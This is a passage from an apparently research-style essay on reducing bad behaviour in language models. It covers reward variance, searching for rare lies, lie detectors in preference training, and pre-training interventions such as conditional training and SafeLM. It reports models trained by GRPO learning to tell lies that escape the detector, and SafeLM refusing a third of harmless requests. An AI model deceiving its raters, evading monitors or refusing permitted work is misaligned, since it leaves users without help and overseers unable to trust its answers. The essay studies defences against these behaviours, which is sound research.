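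The spread of a reward model's scores matters as well as its accuracy. Under the reweighting formula, if $\lambda = 1/\beta$ measures how strongly the reward changes the model, then

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

so the average reward rises fastest when the model's answers get very different scores. Suppose 10% of answers are bad and score 2 points less than the good ones. The variance is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 2^2 = 0.36$. If another reward model ranks every pair the same way but with a gap of only 0.2 points, the variance is 0.0036, so the average reward initially rises 100 times more slowly. The share of bad answers falls about ten times more slowly. Multiplying all the scores by ten would fix this, but it would also magnify every mistake. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes criteria for choosing informative samples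 for DPO and filtering out problematic ones.

### What the savings were measured on

| Study | Saving in labels | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | About tenfold, compared with 30,000 random pairs | How often a simulated rater preferred the new answers |
| Asghari and colleagues | More than tenfold, with 1,000-fold projected | How often a simulated rater preferred the new answers |
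| Melikidze and colleagues | Up to sixfold | General performance after training |
| Xie and colleagues | "Significantly less" data | General performance compared with other versions of DPO |
| Scheurer and colleagues | About 100 samples in total, with no ratio | Quality of summaries |

None of these studies measured whether training removed a bad behaviour that the model had learned in pre-training, and their scores would hardly change if it did. Asghari and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 prompts, which is enough to estimate general quality. But if a model lies in one answer out of 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 answers contain no lies.

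In a direct test, researchers could take a base model with a known bad behaviour and train two copies with the same number of human labels, one by standard RLHF and the other by a more efficient method. They would then compare how often each copy still misbehaved, including in contexts that the training had not covered.

### Searching for a rare behaviour

If a behaviour appears in one output out of 10,000, raters must label about a million random outputs to find 100 examples. If a search step raises the rate to one in 100, they need to label about 10,000. At $1 per label, the cost falls from $1 million to $10,000, plus the cost of the search.

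Choosing from many candidate answers could in principle provide such a search. If the model writes 100 answers to a prompt, the chance that at least one shows the behaviour is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{100} \approx 1\%$$

so about one comparison in 100 would include it, provided that the selection rule always chose the bad answer when there was one. Existing rules look for something else. Double Thompson sampling shows raters the answers that the reward models like best, so it would probably reveal a lie that all the reward models overrate. The disagreement rule would tend to skip that lie, because the reward models agree about it. Both rules could easily miss a bad answer that seems merely average.

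A detector trained to recognise the behaviour gives a more direct search. Suppose it catches 91% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. The share of flagged outputs that are really bad is

$$\frac{0.91 \times 0.0001}{0.91 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.9\%$$

or about one in 110. The developer would screen 1.1 million outputs by computer, and people would label roughly 11,000 of them to find 100 examples.

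The bad outputs that the detector misses may be of a different kind from those it catches. If training removes only the kind the detector catches, about one output in 110,000 will still be bad, and the same detector will find none of the remaining ones. The developer would need another way to search for them, such as a red team or a detector that works differently.

### When the lie convinces the rater

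Finding a lie is not enough if the rater believes it and labels it favourably. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from FAR.AI, notes that people often prefer untrue answers. One remedy is to warn the rater with a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity, but the model might learn to fool the detector.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested which of these happens. They built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with background information and two answers, one true and one that contradicts the background. In one example, an app's internal log records that a fault caused the app to recommend unsuitable content to children. When the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

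Cundy and Gleave's method assumes two kinds of rater. Cheap raters prefer a lie to the truth unless someone warns them, while expensive raters recognise and reject lies. The expensive raters label 5% of the data, about 3,250 examples, to train a lie detector. Cheap raters then label the rest, except for answers that the detector flags, which go to expensive raters. Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds of rater, scoring an undetected lie 2, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

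If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the average score of a lie is

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

which is better than the truth only when $t$ is below one third. A detector that caught half of all lies would therefore be good enough if the model chose its lies at random. In practice it wasn't, because some models learned to tell the lies that got past the detector.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Answers that were lies after training |
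|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that has the model write several answers to each prompt and compares their scores. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, GRPO generally produced models that lied in over 85% of answers. DPO kept the rate below 25% for realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO lets the model try different wordings and find out which score well, while DPO trains it on a fixed pair of answers to each question.

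This complicates the case for more efficient methods, since exploration also reduced the number of labels needed in several of the earlier studies. With the same detector, a more powerful reward model generally led to more lying. Cundy and Gleave also expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn which lies escape detection. When the labels reward successful deception, better sample efficiency could make a model less safe.

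With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the rate of lying approached zero as the KL penalty increased. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and they became increasingly formulaic. At the weakest setting, every answer began with a note about responding with caution and then cited "initial reports". The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

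However, the penalty encouraged honesty because it kept the model close to a mostly honest one. Cundy and Gleave started from Llama models that Meta had already trained to be honest, and they warn that the results may differ for other starting models. If the starting model had learned to lie in pre-training, a strong penalty would help preserve the lying. The experiment therefore shows how to avoid teaching a model to deceive, but it did not test how to remove a behaviour learned in pre-training.

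Many of the lies that escaped had higher detector scores than honest answers but stayed just below the threshold for a warning. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches over 90% of lies, little exploration during training, and a strong penalty for moving away from a trusted model. They also recommend a separate monitor that isn't used in training, to check whether the model has learned to evade the detector.

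The 2025 experiments showed no clear trend with model size. In June 2026, FAR.AI reported that undetected deception fell as model size increased in Llama and Qwen models. It also found that the method did not need the trusted raters, as long as the detector's training data covered the kind of material used in fine-tuning.

That condition will be hard to meet for rare lies, because a developer may have too few real examples to train a detector. The developer could train it on artificial lies instead, but Cundy and Gleave say that more research is needed before developers can rely on such a detector to recognise real ones. The 100 examples from a targeted search might be more useful for improving the detector than for training the model directly, especially if the developer set some aside to test it.

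## Preventing the behaviour during pre-training instead

Better feedback can only remove a behaviour after the model has learned it. A developer could instead leave harmful text out of the pre-training data, mark it as harmful or add examples of good behaviour, so that RLHF has less to remove.

### Marking text as good or bad

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues compared five ways of using preferences during pre-training. The best overall was conditional training, which has four steps:

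1. A scorer rates every sentence of the training text, or every line if the text is code.
2. The developer puts a "good" token before each segment that scores above a threshold and a "bad" token before the others.
3. The model trains on all of the text, predicting the next token as usual.
4. When the finished model writes something, the developer starts its output with the "good" token.

The model still learns from the bad text, but it also learns to tell it apart from the good. If it learned this perfectly, it would write a segment $y$ after the "good" token with probability

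$$\pi(y|\text{good}) = \pi_0(y)\,\frac{P(\text{good}|y)}{P(\text{good})}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the distribution an ordinary model would learn and $P(\text{good}|y)$ is the chance that the scorer marks $y$ as good. This is reweighting again. If the scorer never marks a bad segment as good, the result is the same as with an infinite penalty, but without any reinforcement learning.

The scorer's mistakes go straight into the model, however. Suppose 10% of segments are bad, and the scorer marks 95% of these as bad, along with 1% of the good ones. The share of bad segments among those marked good is

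$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.05}{0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.99} \approx 0.6\%$$

If the bad segments are lies and the scorer detects none of them, the share stays at about 10%. Marking therefore fails for the same reason that RLHF fails when raters can't recognise a lie.

Korbak and colleagues tested three behaviours that software can score easily. A classifier trained on labelled online comments rated how offensive the text was, a second program detected personal information such as names and email addresses, and a third counted violations of a Python style guide. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens, both tiny by current standards.

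Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model did about as well as an ordinary one on a reading test. Filtering out the worst documents was usually the next best method, but for personal information and code style it reduced general ability more than any other method. Training the model directly to make offensive sentences less likely also reduced toxicity, but it made the model do much worse on the reading test.

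### How far later training caught up

Korbak and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn the same thing if conditional training started later. They took models that had completed 50% or 90% of ordinary pre-training and used conditional training for the rest, so that every model was trained on the same amount of text.

| When the model trained with feedback | Items of personal information per 1,000 characters |
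|---|---|
| Throughout | 1.3 |
| Last 50% (about 1.7 billion tokens) | 1.8 |
| Last 10% (about 300 million tokens) | 2.3 |

With either late start, models did not match the one trained with feedback throughout on any of the three tasks. The gap was also large when another language model searched for prompts that would bring out the behaviour. After ten rounds of this search, the model trained with feedback throughout leaked as much personal information as a late-start model did after one. But its leakage kept increasing as the search went on, with no sign of levelling off.

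These results fit the idea that unlearning takes a lot of data, since even half of the training run was not enough. But the models that started late also received less feedback in total, and Korbak and colleagues link the result to the quantity of feedback. A fairer test of unlearning would give both models the same number of scored tokens and vary only when in training those tokens appeared.

The comparison also used supervised late training rather than RLHF. Korbak and colleagues left out their runs with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty because these did worse. The 300 million automatically scored tokens can't be converted into a number of human comparisons either. A rater who compares two answers the model has just written may correct the model far more efficiently than a program that scores sentences from the web.

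Marking has since worked in larger models, at least for toxicity. Korbak and colleagues cite good results from PaLM 2, a Google language model pre-trained with control tokens in only a fraction of its text.

A newer version of the method also makes the mark harder to override. As the investment letter showed, a few sentences of context can change which kind of writer an ordinary model imitates. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the developer set the kind of text directly. Their 3-billion-parameter model receives this setting through a separate part of the network that the text can't change. It withstood hostile prompts that overcame other steering methods in comparable models. The developer still has to know which behaviour to steer away from.

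### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined several methods to train SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) to decide how to treat it. A language model rewrote moderately harmful text to explain the harm. For instance, a web page offering a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a mother tells her child what the picture shows and why it is painful.

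The researchers turned the worst text into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a polite refusal with reasons. They then rewrote these dialogues as articles that teach the same moral lessons. They also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure keeps several possible continuations and repeatedly drops the half most likely to lead to the tag.

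After supervised fine-tuning that included safety examples, all the models refused nearly all harmful requests, whatever text they had read in pre-training. The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models again, this time on harmless mathematics problems:

| Pre-training text | Harmful requests answered after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
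| Safe text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| All of these, with warning tags and the search procedure | About 8% |

When Maini and colleagues introduced the tags only in fine-tuning, the final figure was about 30%. They conclude that unsafe behaviour learned in pre-training persists despite later tuning.

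In the paper's table, the model that had read only safe text answered the most harmful requests, so it is doubtful that models answered them because they had read harmful text. The test seems to measure how firmly a model has learned to refuse, which is what the refusals and moral lessons taught. The results are good evidence that early training makes refusals more durable, but weak evidence about bad behaviour left over from pre-training.

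Some of the improvement may also come from refusing too many harmless requests. Maini and colleagues found little loss of helpfulness on their main test of harmless requests that sound harmful. But Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless requests, compared with 14% to 17% for models of the same size that they trained themselves. When they applied their own fine-tuning to SafeLM's base model, it refused 17.3% of harmless requests but complied with more harmful ones.

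It isn't clear that such training should begin at the start of pre-training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the same rewritten texts, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens. Until then, the models saw only safe text. Under ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were often the safest. Starting at 0% worked best with the search procedure, which depends on a strong association between harmful text and the tag. Later starts also meant fewer rewritten documents, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

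### When toxic text helps

Leaving out harmful text may even make the remaining bad behaviour harder to remove. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. (Kenneth Li led this work, and a different Li was first author of *More RLHF, More Trust?*.) They then tuned the models on the same data and scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100, using prompts about minority groups:

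| Share of 4chan text | Before tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 10% | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 |

The model pre-trained on some 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before tuning, but much less toxic after DPO. Tuning on the same preference data lowered its toxicity score by 22 points, compared with 2.5 for the clean model. The benefit peaked at 10% to 15% 4chan data and shrank at higher proportions.

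Li and colleagues explain this by how the network stores concepts. A network has far more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, they define its entanglement as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

which is 0 if the concept is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. When toxic text is rare, the network may store toxicity in nearly the same direction as something unrelated. Pushing the model away from toxicity then also disturbs the unrelated concept. With more toxic text, the network gives toxicity a direction of its own, which later training can change with less damage.

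In a toy network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, the entanglement of a rare concept fell sharply as the researchers added data about it. The evidence from the larger models is less direct. Probes recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately in a model trained on 4chan data, and some parts of that model had become especially good at it. Li and colleagues also reduced toxicity by shifting the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction during text generation. This worked better in the model whose training data included 10% toxic text, and the same reduction in toxicity did less damage to that model's general ability.

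Their work grew partly out of Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO bypasses the units that produce toxic text without removing them. If tuning can't remove the mechanism, it may help for the network to have a clearly defined one that tuning can suppress.

The result fits the unexpected success of the model that Tice and colleagues trained on misalignment text throughout. It also fits OpenAI's conjecture that such text could let reinforcement learning work with fewer samples.

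The experiment suggests that developers should be careful about removing material about lying from ordinary pre-training text, but it is not a reason to add more lies. The clean text in the experiment had already gone through a toxicity filter, so the model started with little information about toxicity. Every large model, by contrast, already gets plenty of information about lying from novels, court reports and political arguments.

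### Filtering, marking or adding

Filtering can leave a model unable to recognise harm, depending on what the filter removes. SafeLM's safe-only version did badly, and Sam and colleagues also found that training only on safe text produced the least safe base models. In the 4chan experiment, models became steadily better at detecting toxic text as the amount of it in their training data increased.

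*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models trained on data with a subject such as medicine filtered out could still recognise that subject almost as well as ordinary models, and that the gap closed as models got larger. Removing individual tokens made it easier to teach models to refuse questions on the subject, but removing whole documents made it harder.

The suggested explanation is that the model learns to separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. This separation could work for medicine or biological weapons, which have their own vocabulary, but a lie about a poverty rate uses the same words as a true statement. A filter that removed deceit would also have to remove detective stories and warnings about fraud, yet a useful assistant needs to recognise a fraudulent email. Filtering is therefore much better suited to removing dangerous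 knowledge than to preventing dishonesty.

Marking toxic text in the pre-training data preserves the model's knowledge of it, but also its ability to produce it. Marking did not clearly work better than adding toxic text. Li and colleagues tested a model pre-trained on data with a label on every sentence showing whether it was toxic. On prompts about minority groups, this model scored 19, while the 4chan model scored 27.5 after DPO (lower is better). On a second set of prompts, the marked model scored 30 and the 4chan model 13.

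Of the ways to prevent behaviour that resembles deceit during pre-training, adding good examples has the best evidence. Tice and colleagues found that after they added text about well-behaved AI systems, filtering out other text about AI helped only slightly more, and most of that extra benefit disappeared after tuning.

Minder and colleagues inserted short example comments in the assistant's own voice into about 10% of the training documents. In each comment, a future assistant reflects on what it has just read, according to a written set of principles. The models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens, and the comments added only about 0.5% to the training text.

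The researchers then tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. The model trained with comments throughout pre-training chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model. Neither filtering nor adding the comments only at the end of pre-training gave a comparable improvement, though late comments were enough to make the model resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals).

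The gain on the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning data used the same voice as the comments. If the assistant learned to answer in another style, much of what the model had learned about good conduct no longer affected its choices. The test measured which of two answers the model considered more probable, not how it would act. Minder and colleagues say that testing strategic deception would require more capable models, and they don't know whether the benefit would survive reinforcement learning.

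A developer worried about deceit would probably do best to keep most of the text that describes it, add many examples of an assistant behaving honestly, and mark passages only where a scorer is reliable.

### The cost of a late discovery

The cost of marking text depends on the size of the scorer. As a rough rule, a network needs two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it. Scoring the text with a network of $N_s$ parameters and then training a model of $N$ parameters on it therefore adds

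$$\frac{2N_s}{6N} = \frac{N_s}{3N}$$

to the computing bill. A scorer with 1 billion parameters would add about 0.3% for a model with 100 billion. In small experiments the balance is different. Maini and colleagues used a scorer with 7 billion parameters, and running it over all the text for a 1.7-billion-parameter model would cost about 1.4 times as much as the training itself.

The scorer also needs labels. Maini and colleagues trained a scorer on 10,000 examples rated by GPT-4, fewer than the 33,000 prompts for which OpenAI's contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT. But an AI's labels miss the bad behaviour that the AI can't recognise, and experts who can recognise a subtle lie charge as much to label web pages as to label a chatbot's answers. A developer saves money on labels only if a scorer trained on a small sample generalises to billions of sentences.

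Correcting mistakes costs more. If a developer learns after pre-training that the scorer approved a certain kind of manipulation, they have to correct the marks and train the model again from the start. Castillo and colleagues describe the same problem for a developer who later wants to control something that nobody marked. They solve it by marking the text with 844 general features, which the developer can combine afterwards to describe a behaviour. In an online discussion of the work by Korbak and colleagues, someone suggested testing a reward model through fine-tuning and using it in pre-training only once it had proved reliable.

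Mistakes in post-training are much easier to correct. After Minder and colleagues trained their finished models further on 60,000 chemistry examples, the models complied with between 20% and 60% of harmful requests on one test, up from about 2%. Starting the comments at the beginning of pre-training gave no clear protection against this. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought compliance back to about 2% in every model.

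### Whether RLHF would need fewer labels

Better pre-training should reduce how much RLHF has to change. In the earlier worked example, 10% of the base model's answers were bad, and the reward model had to score good answers 2 points higher than bad ones to bring this down to 0.2%. If better pre-training lowered the starting rate to 1%, a difference of 0.8 points would be enough. People would then need to prefer the good answer only 69% of the time instead of 88%, so RLHF could reach the same result with less accurate raters.

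It might still need more labels, because the remaining bad answers would be harder to find. If the model writes two answers independently and gives a bad one with probability $p$, the chance that exactly one of them is bad is $2p(1-p)$. To collect 200 such pairs, raters would have to compare about

$$\frac{200}{2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 1{,}100 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{200}{2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 10{,}100$$

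pairs for starting rates of 10% and 1%. A developer who is content with what pre-training has achieved can skip this work. One who wants to remove the rest needs a search for revealing cases even more than before.

The 4chan experiment comes closest to measuring how pre-training affects how well feedback works, because every model received the same preference data. Feedback had more effect on the model pre-trained on more toxic text, which is some evidence against simple prevention. However, an AI system produced the labels, and Li and colleagues did not vary the number of labels, so the result doesn't show how many human labels the toxic text would have saved.

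Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety data from 0% to 60% of the fine-tuning examples. Most of the improvement in resistance to jailbreaks came with the first 5%, or about 15,000 of 300,000 conversations. Adding safety examples had little effect on the moral dilemmas, and models trained on the comments from the start of pre-training did better at every level of safety data. Those comments made up about 0.5% of the pre-training text but had a large effect on the dilemmas. The safety examples mostly taught models to refuse harmful requests, so examples about honesty might have narrowed the gap.
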